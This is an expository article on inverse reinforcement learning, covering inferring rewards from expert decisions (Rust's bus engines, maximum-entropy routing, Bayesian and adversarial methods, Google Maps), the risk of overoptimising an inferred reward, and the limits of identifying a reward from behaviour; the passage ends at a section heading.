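# Inverse reinforcement learning from human experts and the risk of overoptimising the inferred reward

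## What does it mean to infer a reward from experts, and why do it?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from records of people's decisions. The reward function is a numerical score that would explain those decisions. Usually, a computer then trains its own decision rule to maximise that score. Engineers have applied the approach to driving, robotics and route planning. Researchers have also tried it on doctors' treatment decisions and on the answers people write for language models, and economists use a closely related method to predict how people would respond to a tax that doesn't exist yet.

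The people in the records are called experts, though this need only mean that someone thinks their decisions are worth learning from. A demonstration is one recorded sequence of the situations an expert faced and the actions the expert took. The inferred reward is meant to capture what the experts were trying to achieve, though it may capture something else. If it is right, a machine can use it to act in situations the experts never faced, and perhaps do better than they did.

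### Finding a policy and finding a reward

Nearly all of this work rests on one mathematical model, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations a decision maker can be in), a set of actions, and a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s. Transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action and not on how the decision maker got there. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward by a further factor of β for every step of waiting. A policy gives, for each state, the probability of each action, and its value from a starting state is the discounted total it can expect to collect:

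expected value of r(s₀,a₀) + β r(s₁,a₁) + β² r(s₂,a₂) + …

For example, the economics paper *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher either kept the engine or replaced it. The state is the mileage since the last replacement. If he kept the engine, the mileage went up by that month's driving. If he replaced it, the mileage went back to zero and the company paid several thousand dollars. The reward is the negative of the cost.

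Suppose somebody hands over all the costs. Finding the best policy is then a matter of calculation. The best achievable value V of each state has to satisfy Bellman's equation,

V(s) = the largest, over actions a, of r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′),

which says that a state is worth the best available mix of reward now and value later. A computer can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side again and again. Each round shrinks the error by at least a factor of β, and once V has settled, the best action in each state is the one that attains the maximum. Where there are too many states, or nobody knows the transition probabilities, reinforcement learning approximates the answer by trial and error. It works very well when the reward is obvious. In chess a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and programs that played themselves under that rule became better than any human.

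In the inverse problem, the decisions are known and the costs must be inferred. Rust's paper already describes this, in a footnote, as the "inverse" of the usual exercise in operations research. Rust had ten years of monthly records and Zurcher's figures for the price of a replacement, and he based his estimates on 104 buses. He did not know the cost of running an old engine. That cost included Zurcher's own sense of the ridership and goodwill that the company lost when a bus broke down, which no ledger records. Rust had no data on breakdowns or routine maintenance costs either, so he could not separate goodwill from the rest and estimated the sum.

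Mileage at replacement varied from 82,400 to 387,300, far too much for a fixed mileage rule to explain. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher knew things that weren't in the records, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly or a shop having no free service bay. Under this assumption, his choices look partly random to an outsider, who can look for the costs that make those choices most probable.

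The inferred reward depends heavily on how far ahead Zurcher was looking. The 37 buses bought in 1975 had engines that cost $7,513 to replace. If Zurcher weighed next month's costs almost as heavily as this month's (β = 0.9999), Rust's estimates imply that these buses' monthly running costs rose by about $1.70 for every 5,000 miles on the engine. If he cared only about the current month (β = 0), the same decisions imply a rise of about $70. This assumption changes the inferred running costs some forty-fold, yet the two versions fit the records almost equally well. Rust concluded that Zurcher was not short-sighted, but the test gave a p-value of 0.053 for these buses (the evidence was somewhat stronger for newer ones). Ferrall (2021) rebuilt the data from the raw files in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* and got 0.078. Common sense may be a better argument that Zurcher looked ahead.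 If he didn't, a bus with 250,000 miles on its engine would cost roughly $3,500 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine, which is hard to believe when the garage could overhaul the engine for $7,513.

An assumption that links a reward to behaviour is called a behavioural model. Every method of inferring rewards has one, stated or not.

### Where the idea came from

Economists had long treated choices as evidence of preferences, an approach called revealed preference. In 1973 Daniel McFadden gave them a statistical model for one-off choices, and Rust extended it to sequences in which each decision changes the later options. In control engineering, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 when a given controller for a linear system is optimal for some cost function, and his question led to the field of inverse optimal control.

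Stuart Russell later brought the problem to machine learning in a conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). He asked how to find the reward an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell worked out the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. The set always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, which suggests that behaviour alone may not be enough to identify the reward. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal.

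In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the methods of economists and computer scientists and find that the two fields ended up with much the same equations. But economists mostly want to predict what people will do when circumstances change, while computer scientists want a machine that acts well. Denmark, for instance, has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data reveal little about what a lower tax would do. By first inferring what Danish car owners want, economists could compute the likely effect. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off and bring in more revenue. In computer science, Ng and Russell gave two motives for inferring rewards, which were to build a machine that acts well and to model how humans and animals learn.

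### Why not just copy the expert?

The obvious alternative to inferring a reward is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action directly. One collects pairs of situations and expert actions, then adjusts a model, such as a neural network, to reduce the difference between its predictions and what the expert did. The method is simple and often works. It also needs no theory of why the expert acted, so it avoids the errors that a wrong theory would introduce.

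Its best-known weakness is covariate shift. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that each small mistake a cloned policy makes takes it slightly away from the situations in the demonstrations. It has less data to guide it there, so it makes larger mistakes, and the errors build up until the robot is in a state no expert ever visited. One remedy is to let the robot drive, ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, and retrain. This works, but it takes a great deal of the expert's time.

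Another option is to write the reward by hand, but for many tasks nobody knows how. Rawat and Rust borrow the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A reward that looks sensible can also have an optimal policy that nobody wants. If a cleaning robot gets a reward for each bit of dirt it picks up, the best policy is to tip the dirt out and pick it up again.

Inferring the reward from demonstrations avoids both copying the expert's actions and writing a reward by hand. Most algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward to explain the experts' behaviour better and adjusting a policy to score better under that reward. The attraction is that a reward may still apply where a copied action doesn't. Gammelli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to cross a city quickly and can learn from an expert's routes. A robot that copies the expert learns to turn right at a certain junction, but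 this doesn't tell it what to do at a junction the expert never passed. A robot that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, claimed more generally that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

Some evidence supports this. Rawat and Rust report an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged "ant". After the researchers disabled two of its legs, a policy trained only to imitate failed completely. When the ant was retrained with a reward inferred from the same kind of demonstrations, it learned a new crawling gait. At a much larger scale, a Google Maps team fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting routes improved on earlier ones by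 16 to 24 per cent on the team's measure of quality.

The inferred reward can also fail to transfer. If the inference confuses what drivers want with how city traffic happens to flow, a car may do well in town and badly on country roads. Rawat and Rust point out that the car is then little better off than a behavioural clone.

The crawling ant also shows the risk of training on an inferred reward. No demonstrator had moved like that. A cloned policy is trained to match the experts' actions, so it reaches states they never visited mostly by accident. A policy trained on a reward moves towards whatever scores highest, and if the highest scores lie in states the experts never visited, it goes there. In those states the reward is an extrapolation. The extrapolation held up for the ant, but nothing in the procedure distinguishes a clever new gait from behaviour that scores well only because the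 inferred reward is too high.

### Three things one might mean by the experts' values

"What the experts value" is an ambiguous phrase, and much of the trouble with inferred rewards hides in it.

Experts do things, and the records show what. Experts also say what they value, in guidelines, interviews and answers to questionnaires. And there is what they would endorse on reflection, with the relevant facts in front of them and time to think. The three can come apart in one person. Zurcher's diary shows when he replaced engines. Asked about it, he might have said that he put passengers first. Shown ten years of figures, he might have agreed that he had been leaving some engines in too long, and changed his practice. (The last two are invented; Rust's paper records no such conversation.)

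In professional tennis, for example, the reward is hardly in doubt, since a server wants to win the game. Yet Anderson and colleagues (2025), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, found that professionals do not choose the direction of their serves in the way that would win most often, and attributed this to mistaken beliefs about what each serve achieves. An observer who assumed optimal play would have to conclude that the players wanted something other than to win.

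Demonstrations are evidence of what experts do, but the aim is usually to optimise what they would endorse. The true reward here means the function that would score outcomes as the experts value them on reflection. It is an idealisation, because experts may disagree with one another and a single expert may have no settled view of cases that have never come up. Researchers know the true reward only in simulated tests, where they wrote it themselves.

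### Regret and overoptimisation

With a true reward in hand, at least on paper, one can say how badly a policy does. Its regret is the true reward lost by following it instead of the best available policy:

regret of a policy = (expected total true reward of the best policy) − (expected total true reward of this policy).

Zero regret means that nothing better was possible. Experts have regret as well, which is why there is room to improve on them.

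Overoptimisation means optimising an inferred reward past the point where further gains in it lower the true reward. No engine in Zurcher's records reached 400,000 miles. Suppose, as an invented example, that the inferred running costs are about right up to 300,000 miles, where there are plenty of data, and much too low beyond that, and that training starts from a cautious policy that replaces engines early. Delaying replacement to 250,000 miles saves money by both the inferred and the true costs. Delaying it to 450,000 still appears to save money by the inferred costs, but the true costs rise because buses break down with passengers on board. Somewhere between those two mileages, further delay starts to raise the true costs while still lowering the inferred ones, and nobody could tell where from the inferred costs alone.

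A policy can have high regret without being overoptimised. For example, a faithful clone of a poor expert has high regret even though nobody optimised a reward to train it. An overoptimised policy can also still be better than the expert it learned from, although stopping the optimisation earlier would have produced a better one.

A policy trained on a reward inferred from experts may reproduce their errors, because the inference method treated those errors as preferences. It may improve on the experts by their own standard, making the decisions they would have made with more time or better information. Or it may score well by a standard they do not hold. A single policy can mix these outcomes, copying one habit, correcting another and replacing a third with something no expert would accept. Improving on the experts is hard to distinguish from abandoning their standard, because in both cases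 the policy departs from what the experts did and the inferred reward goes up.

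## How is a reward function extracted from expert decisions?

Methods for inferring a reward function differ in their test for whether a reward explains the experts' decisions, and in their rule for choosing among the many rewards that do.

### One driver and three routes

The inference is easiest to see in a single choice that requires no planning. In this invented example, an ambulance driver's reward for a route is −(a × minutes + b × risky crossings), where a and b are unknown weights. Route A takes 10 minutes and has no risky crossings, route B takes 8 minutes and has one, and route C takes 12 minutes and has none. The driver takes A 73 per cent of the time when the only alternative is B, and 73 per cent of the time when the only alternative is C.

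A driver who always took the best route would never vary, so the inference needs a behavioural model that leaves room for variation. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an option rises exponentially with its value:

P(option) = exp(value of that option) / (sum of exp(value) over all the options).

This formula is known as the softmax. With two options, it makes the logarithm of the odds equal to the difference between their values. Odds of 73 to 27 are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. So:

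A over B: −10a − (−8a − b) = b − 2a = 1

A over C: −10a − (−12a) = 2a = 1

This gives a = 0.5 and b = 2, so the driver counts a risky crossing as four extra minutes. The weights also predict choices that aren't in the records. With all three routes open, the driver should take A about 58 per cent of the time and B and C about 21 per cent each. A new six-minute route with one crossing should be as attractive as A.

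The ratio of the weights means more than their size. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that choices cannot separate the scale of the reward from the temperature, which sets how random the choices are. Researchers usually fix the temperature at 1, as the formula above does. At a temperature of 2, the same records would give a = 1 and b = 4, and a crossing would still count as much as four minutes.

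### Matching the expert's totals

Driving, flying and treating patients involve long sequences of decisions, and nobody can list every option with its value. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way round this. They describe each state by a list of features, such as whether the car has just hit something or which lane it is in, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. For any policy one can add up how much of each feature it collects over time, on average and with the usual discounting. The policy's value is then

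w₁ × (total of feature 1) + w₂ × (total of feature 2) + …

Two policies with the same totals therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are. A machine that matches the expert's totals scores as well as the expert on the expert's own reward, even if nobody finds out what that reward is.

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, with a cap on the overall size of the weights.
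3. If the margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise, train the best policy for those weights, add its totals to the collection, and go back to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop stops after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. It returns a collection of policies, at least one of which performs within the tolerance of the expert under the true reward. A person can inspect the policies and pick one, or the machine can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen so that the average feature totals match the expert's. The weights from the last round are a by-product, and Abbeel and Ng say they need not be the expert's.

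One test of inverse reinforcement learning used a grid of 16,384 cells divided into 64 blocks, each with its own unknown reward. The method performed nearly as well as the expert after a few demonstrations. A policy that copied the expert's action in every cell where it had seen one, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations to do as well.

Their second test used a simulated motorway. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately awful, and the algorithm recognisably reproduced all five. In one style, the driver stayed off the road and swerved back on to hit cars in the right-hand lane. In another, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, hitting any in the way. Both demonstrations had the same collision rate. Yet the weight on collisions was 0.108 for the driver who aimed at cars, the largest of the six weights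 reported for that style. For the driver who ignored cars, it was 0.009, compared with 0.81 for being in the middle lane. In this test, the method apparently distinguished a goal from a side effect. However, the researchers had picked each policy by inspection after 30 rounds, and their theory gives no guarantees about the weights.

In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues developed the margin idea into maximum margin planning, which requires a wider margin over behaviour that differs more from the demonstration. The margin causes trouble when the expert is inconsistent. If a driver sometimes takes route A and sometimes route B, no reward can make each route score clearly higher than the other.

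### Maximum entropy

Matching totals also leaves the policy undetermined, because many mixtures of routes have the same average length and the same average number of turns. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolves this with a rule from statistical physics. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's feature averages, the method selects the one with the greatest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the match allows and so adds no preference that the averages don't require.

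Write f(path) for the features added up along a path. Maximising the entropy −Σ P(path) log P(path), subject to the matching constraint, gives

P(path) = exp(w·f(path)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(path)) over all paths.

This is Boltzmann rationality applied to whole paths. The multipliers w that enforce the constraint are also the weights of the reward.

To find them, one looks for the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

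L(w) = w·(expert's average features) − log Z(w).

The slope of the first term with respect to w is the expert's average. The slope of log Z(w) is Σ f(path) exp(w·f(path)) / Z(w), and since exp(w·f(path)) / Z(w) is just P(path), this is the average of the features under the model's own policy. So

gradient of L = expert's feature averages − policy's feature averages.

If the policy makes more left turns on average than the experts did, the weight on left turns goes down. Learning stops when the two averages match. In a deterministic environment, every local maximum of L is also a global maximum, so gradient ascent with small steps reaches the best fit.

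To run the loop on the ambulance records, suppose the two pairs of routes come up equally often. The driver then averages 10 minutes and 0.135 crossings a trip. Starting from a = b = 0, the model chooses at random and averages 10 minutes and 0.25 crossings. The minutes already match, so the first steps raise only b. At b = 1 the model takes A over B 73 per cent of the time and the crossings match too, but it still picks the slow route C half the time it is offered, and its average trip has risen to 10.23 minutes. Raising a to correct this makes the model choose the quick route B more often, so b must rise again. The weights settle at a = 0.5 and b = 2.

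A city has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination, giving each road segment the combined weight of all the routes that continue from it. These totals determine the probability of each turn. A forward pass from the origin then gives the expected number of visits to each segment, which is used to calculate the policy's feature averages. The method returns the reward weights and a policy that chooses each turn at random according to these probabilities.

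The combined weight of all possible routes can be infinite. If every extra segment doubles the number of possible routes and adds a penalty of less than log 2 (about 0.69), the longer routes together always outweigh the shorter ones, and the model predicts a driver who circles forever. Engineers who later used the method at Google ran into this problem when the inferred penalties came close to zero.

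The original test used 12 weeks of satellite-positioning records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each path by road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. On 7,403 trips that the researchers had held back, the model's most likely route shared on average 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72.4 per cent for the fastest route and 75.3 per cent for maximum margin planning. Rawat and Rust say the model predicted nearly 80 per cent of paths correctly, but this overstates the result, because the model got at least nine-tenths of the distance right on only 53 per cent of trips.

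Roads are nearly deterministic, since a driver who turns left ends up on the left. When outcomes depend on chance, the 2008 version has a flaw that Rawat and Rust call a risk-seeking bias. It gives exponentially more weight to paths with higher reward, including those that went well by luck. For example, a gamble with equal chances of a reward of 0 or 4 averages 2, but the model scores it at log((e⁰ + e⁴)/2), or about 3.3, and so predicts that experts will gamble more than they would. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues fixed this by using causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the expert's choices and leaves out the randomness in the world.

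### How economists reached the same formula

Economists had derived the softmax from a different assumption, that the person knows things the researcher doesn't, as Zurcher did. Each action a in state s has a value Q(s,a), which combines the reward now with the rewards expected later. It also has a term ε(a) that the person sees and the researcher doesn't. The person makes no mistakes and always takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a).

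Everything then depends on how the hidden terms vary. Rust let them follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, with spread σ. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows the logistic curve, so

P(A over B) = P(ε(B) − ε(A) < Q(A) − Q(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q(A) − Q(B))/σ)),

which is the two-option softmax at temperature σ. With any number of actions,

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ), summing over all actions a′.

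The values obey a smoothed version of Bellman's equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ), summing over all actions a.

As σ shrinks to zero, V(s) becomes the ordinary maximum. Rawat and Rust show that maximising causal entropy leads to exactly these equations. When β = 0, the future no longer affects the choice and, as van der Laan and colleagues note, the model reduces to the one-off choice model that McFadden introduced. The ambulance example uses this model.

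The two accounts use the same formula but explain the driver's choices differently. On the economists' account, the driver had good reasons for taking B on 27 per cent of trips, perhaps an empty crossing or a gentler road for the patient, which weren't recorded. On the other common reading of Boltzmann rationality, those choices were mistakes. The records and the inferred weights are the same either way, but a policy trained to maximise the inferred reward always takes A. This corrects the driver's choices if they were mistakes, but discards what the driver knew if there were good reasons for them.

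### A distribution over rewards

The methods so far settle on one set of weights, however thin the evidence. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to infer a probability for every possible reward. One begins with a prior, which says how plausible each reward r was before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies in the evidence:

P(r | demonstrations) ∝ P(r) × (product, over the expert's decisions, of P(action taken | state, r)).

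The last factor is again a softmax. Nobody can compute the result for every reward, so the algorithm takes a random walk through the space of rewards. At each step, it makes a small change to the current reward, works out the best policy for the new one, and checks how well that policy explains the demonstrations. It always accepts a better fit, and it accepts a worse one with a probability that depends on how much worse it is. The method returns the rewards visited over a long run, which form a sample from the distribution.

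In the ambulance case, suppose the 73 per cent came from only 11 choices for each pair, with the driver taking A in 8 of them. The standard error of each log-odds would be roughly 0.7. Shifting just the A-over-C figure by that amount would change the inferred penalty for a crossing from four minutes to either about three or more than eight. A sample of rewards would show this spread, while a single best fit would give only the four-minute figure. Training a policy on the average of the sampled rewards loses much of this benefit, because the average hides how much they differ.

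The prior can also matter a great deal. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's original maximum-margin method amounts to picking the most probable reward under an unstated prior that favours rewards of zero in most states.

Solving the planning problem again for every proposed reward function is slow. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) speeds this up by sampling the values of actions and calculating the rewards from them, which is much easier. Its sampler was the first of this kind to handle continuous spaces.

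The softmax in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian model differs slightly from the one economists use, because it scores each action by what would follow if the expert behaved perfectly from then on. Ziebart and colleagues object with an example of three equally good routes to the same place, where the first junction separates one route from the other two. The best route after each turn is equally good, so the Bayesian model splits the turns evenly, giving the lone route 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third, because in the smoothed Bellman equation a turn that keeps two equally good routes open is worth log 2 more than a turn that leaves only one. Which model is right depends on whether drivers choose whole routes or decide junction by junction.

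### Adversarial methods

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* also interprets the weights from step 2 of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as a classifier that separates the expert from every policy found so far. It interprets step 4 as a search for a policy that the classifier classifies as the expert. Adversarial methods do this with neural networks and don't need a list of features or the transition probabilities.

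The best known is generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon published in 2016. A discriminator D takes a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the expert. Rawat and Rust give the objective as

min over π, max over D, of E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λ × (entropy of π),

where π is the policy and λ sets how much randomness to encourage. Each round trains D to separate the expert's actions from the policy's, then uses reinforcement learning to move the policy towards actions that D attributes to the expert. Ideally it ends when the two are indistinguishable and D is ½ everywhere.

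GAIL returns a policy rather than a reward function. The policy is trained to maximise log D, which could therefore be called a reward, but at the end of successful training log D is the same for every action and gives no information about what the expert wanted. Earlier in training, it reflects how often the expert and the policy visit each state, which depends on the environment as well as on anyone's goals.

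Fu and colleagues' adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, changes the form of the discriminator so that a reusable reward comes out. Its discriminator is

D = exp(F) / (exp(F) + π(a|s)), with F = g(s,a) + β h(s′) − h(s).

Both g and h are neural networks. The form of F follows from the softmax model of the expert. At temperature 1, a softmax expert satisfies log P(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). When D is optimal and the policy matches the expert, exp(F) equals the expert's probability of the action, so F = Q(s,a) − V(s). If each action has only one possible outcome, this equals r(s,a) + β V(s′) − V(s). Therefore g can represent the reward while h represents the value of being in a state, which changes when the environment does. After training, one keeps g and discards h.

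Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and g takes only the state as input. Otherwise the separation is approximate. In the crippled-ant experiment, GAIL produced the policy that failed, and AIRL produced the reward that led to the crawling gait.

Adversarial training is less stable because its two networks keep adjusting to each other. Researchers have since applied it to language models. Others have supplemented demonstrations with rankings of which ones were better.

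### What "route quality" means in the Google Maps study

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports the largest published test, which directly compares three of the four families. The test used 110 million trips from a two-week period, on a road network with about 200 million states. The Google Maps team removed trips that had loops or poor positioning data and those that were unusually long.

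Inferring a reward suits route planning because every destination needs a different policy, but the same road rewards work for all of them. The rewards came from a small neural network plus a separate adjustable number for each road segment in the world. These per-segment numbers make up nearly all of the 360 million parameters. As before, the gradient subtracts the roads the policy would use from the roads the traveller used.

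Computing the full maximum-entropy policy at this scale takes a lot of computation. The team's algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, uses that policy only for the first H steps from the traveller's path, then follows the single best route to the destination. The algorithm is equivalent to maximum entropy when H is unlimited, to the junction-by-junction model from the Bayesian work when H = 1, and to maximum margin planning when H = 0. The most accurate setting was H = 10, which also trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. The team suggests that people may weigh up nearby alternatives and simplify beyond that.

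*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports a 16 to 24 per cent gain in "route quality", the share of held-out trips on which the recommended route exactly matches the one the traveller took. The paper also calls this "route match rate", which is a better name. The percentages are relative. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent of trips, or about seven percentage points. The overlap between the two routes, a less strict measure, rose from 69.1 to 72.1 per cent. The 24 per cent gain is for mopeds and other two-wheelers and comes from nine test cities, although the abstract uses the phrase "global scale".

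The team compared the methods in the same nine cities. These are the exact-match rates, with each learned method's best result:

| Method | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Maximum margin planning | 48.5% | 52.3% |
| Bayesian (single most probable reward) | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Maximum entropy | 50.1% | 54.9% |
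| Receding horizon | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The last three were within a percentage point of one another. The form of the reward mattered more. Maximum entropy with a simple linear reward matched 45.2 per cent of car trips, and adding a number for every road to that reward accounted for most of the rise to 50.1 per cent.

The per-road numbers also make the reward less like a statement of preferences. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate, so Google Maps sent people on a long detour down a narrow street, even though the gate is almost never closed. Travellers kept driving through, and the algorithm learned to favour that road. This improved the service, but it came from recording where people go. A planner could learn nothing from it about a gate in another town, and the numbers cannot be moved to another region.

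A match rate can show that the new routes predict travellers' choices better than the old ones did, but not that they improve on those choices, because a route that was quicker and safer than the one somebody took would count as a miss. The trips also come from people who had navigation switched on, so some of them presumably record travellers following Google's earlier advice. That makes the trips a poorer record of what people would have chosen for themselves, but it doesn't account for the gain, because it would tend to favour the old baseline. Barnes mentions live experiments in which the new reward did well with users, but gives no figures for journey times, safety or satisfaction.

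## Can expert behaviour determine the reward?

Even if the behavioural model is correct and an observer knows from unlimited records exactly how often the expert takes each action in each state, many different rewards will usually explain the behaviour equally well. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives the simplest example, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, as does any other constant reward.

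Boltzmann rationality rules out the zero reward unless the choices are random, because an expert with nothing to gain would have no reason to favour any option. In general, an expert who sometimes takes a worse option reveals more than one who never does. The ambulance driver who took route A 73 per cent of the time turned out to count a risky crossing as four extra minutes. If the driver had always taken A, an observer could conclude only that a crossing counts as at least two minutes, the time route B saves, with no upper limit.

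### Potential shaping

Sequences of decisions add another kind of ambiguity. In this invented example, a courier is in one of three states: at base, at the depot, or finished. From base, the courier can deliver a parcel directly, for a reward of 5, or stop at the depot to collect a second parcel, for a reward of 2. Delivering both parcels from the depot then brings a reward of 4, and there are no rewards after that. With a discount factor β of 0.9, stopping is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, which is more than the 5 for delivering directly.

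If the reward for stopping changes to 11 and the reward for the onward delivery changes to −6, stopping is worth 11 + 0.9 × (−6), which is still 5.6. The courier behaves as before, but the new reward describes someone who likes stopping at the depot and dislikes making deliveries from it.

This change is an example of potential shaping. One picks any number Φ for each state and adds the following to the reward for each step:

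β Φ(next state) − Φ(present state).

Here Φ is 10 at the depot and 0 elsewhere, so stopping gains 9 and the onward delivery loses 10. Along any path, the amount added on arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, once both are discounted. Only −Φ(starting state) remains, which is the same for every path from that start. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that potential shaping never changes the optimal policy. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change preserves the optimal policy in every environment. The network h in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is a potential of this kind.

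### The scale of the reward

As the ambulance example showed, choices determine the weights only relative to the temperature. A driver with weights of 5 and 20 and ten times the temperature behaves exactly like one with weights of 0.5 and 2.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that assuming the wrong temperature only rescales the inferred reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But the scale matters when somebody adds another term to the reward. A toll that lowers the reward by 1 counts as much as two minutes of driving for the driver with the smaller weights, but only 12 seconds for the driver with the larger ones. The scale also matters when somebody adds up the rewards inferred for several drivers at the same assumed temperature, because the most consistent drivers get the largest weights and so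 affect the total most. Other errors in the behavioural model can do more harm than a wrong temperature.

### What remains open in the training environment

Skalse and Abate describe the remaining ambiguity exactly for three behavioural models. Two are the softmax models from the previous section: the Bayesian one, which scores each action as if the expert would act perfectly afterwards, and the one that maximises causal entropy. If the temperature is known, two rewards produce the same behaviour under either softmax model exactly when they differ by potential shaping and a second change called S′-redistribution.

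This second change applies when the reward for an action depends on where the action leads. It shifts reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. It can also give any reward to outcomes that never occur.

In the third model, the expert always acts optimally, and its behaviour determines the reward much less precisely. For almost any choice of state values, one can find rewards under which the expert's actions achieve exactly those values and all other actions fall short by an arbitrary amount.

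None of this matters much as long as the policy runs in the environment where the expert was observed, with the same discount factor. For the two softmax models, all the rewards that fit the behaviour rank policies in the same order, so it doesn't matter which one an algorithm returns. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly without explaining it. Yet at a temperature of 1 it differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, so the policy that maximises it in the same environment also maximises the true reward.

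If an expert always acts optimally and takes every action that ties for best, all the reward functions that fit its behaviour have the same optimal policies. They can still rank the other policies completely differently, which matters if the machine cannot carry out an optimal policy and has to choose between imperfect ones.

### When the environment changes

The ambiguity becomes serious when we use the inferred reward in new situations, which was the main reason to infer it. The table gives the value of the courier's two options in the original setting and in two new ones. In the first new setting, the courier discounts the future more heavily. In the second, the van breaks down at the depot half the time, which ends the day.

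| Setting | Direct delivery | Stopping, original reward | Stopping, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed (β = 0.9) | 5 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| β = 0.7 | 5 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Breakdowns half the time (β = 0.9) | 5 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

In both new settings, the original reward favours direct delivery, while the shaped reward favours stopping. The shaped reward gives 11 for stopping and subtracts the excess when the courier makes the onward delivery. If that delivery often doesn't happen, the courier often keeps the full 11. Recalculating the shaping for the new conditions would make it cancel again, but this requires knowing Φ, which can't be inferred from the behaviour.

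Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. To use invented numbers, suppose one reward gives 3 for moving straight right and 0 for the diagonals, while another gives −3 for moving straight right and 3 for each diagonal, with all signs reversed for moves to the left. Both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, so behaviour on the slippery grid cannot distinguish them. If the grid stops being slippery, so that the agent always moves straight, it should go right under the first reward but left under the second.

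They prove that the problem can arise after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, even if it affects only one state. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, as long as actions affect what happens next. In each case, two rewards can fit the expert equally well but rank policies in the new setting as differently as possible. Tiny changes are enough because the potential has no size limit. With Φ = −100 at the depot, lowering β from 0.9 to 0.89 makes the shaped reward favour direct delivery, while the original still favours stopping.

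These are worst cases. That potential would give stopping a reward of −88 and the onward delivery a reward of 104, and an algorithm with any preference for small or simple rewards would not choose those numbers. Skalse and Abate sketch how such a preference could help if the true reward is probably simple too. The assumption behind Fu and colleagues' guarantee, that the true reward depends only on the state, helps in a similar way. But the transfer then depends on an assumption that the expert's behaviour cannot confirm.

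### Fixing the reward of one action

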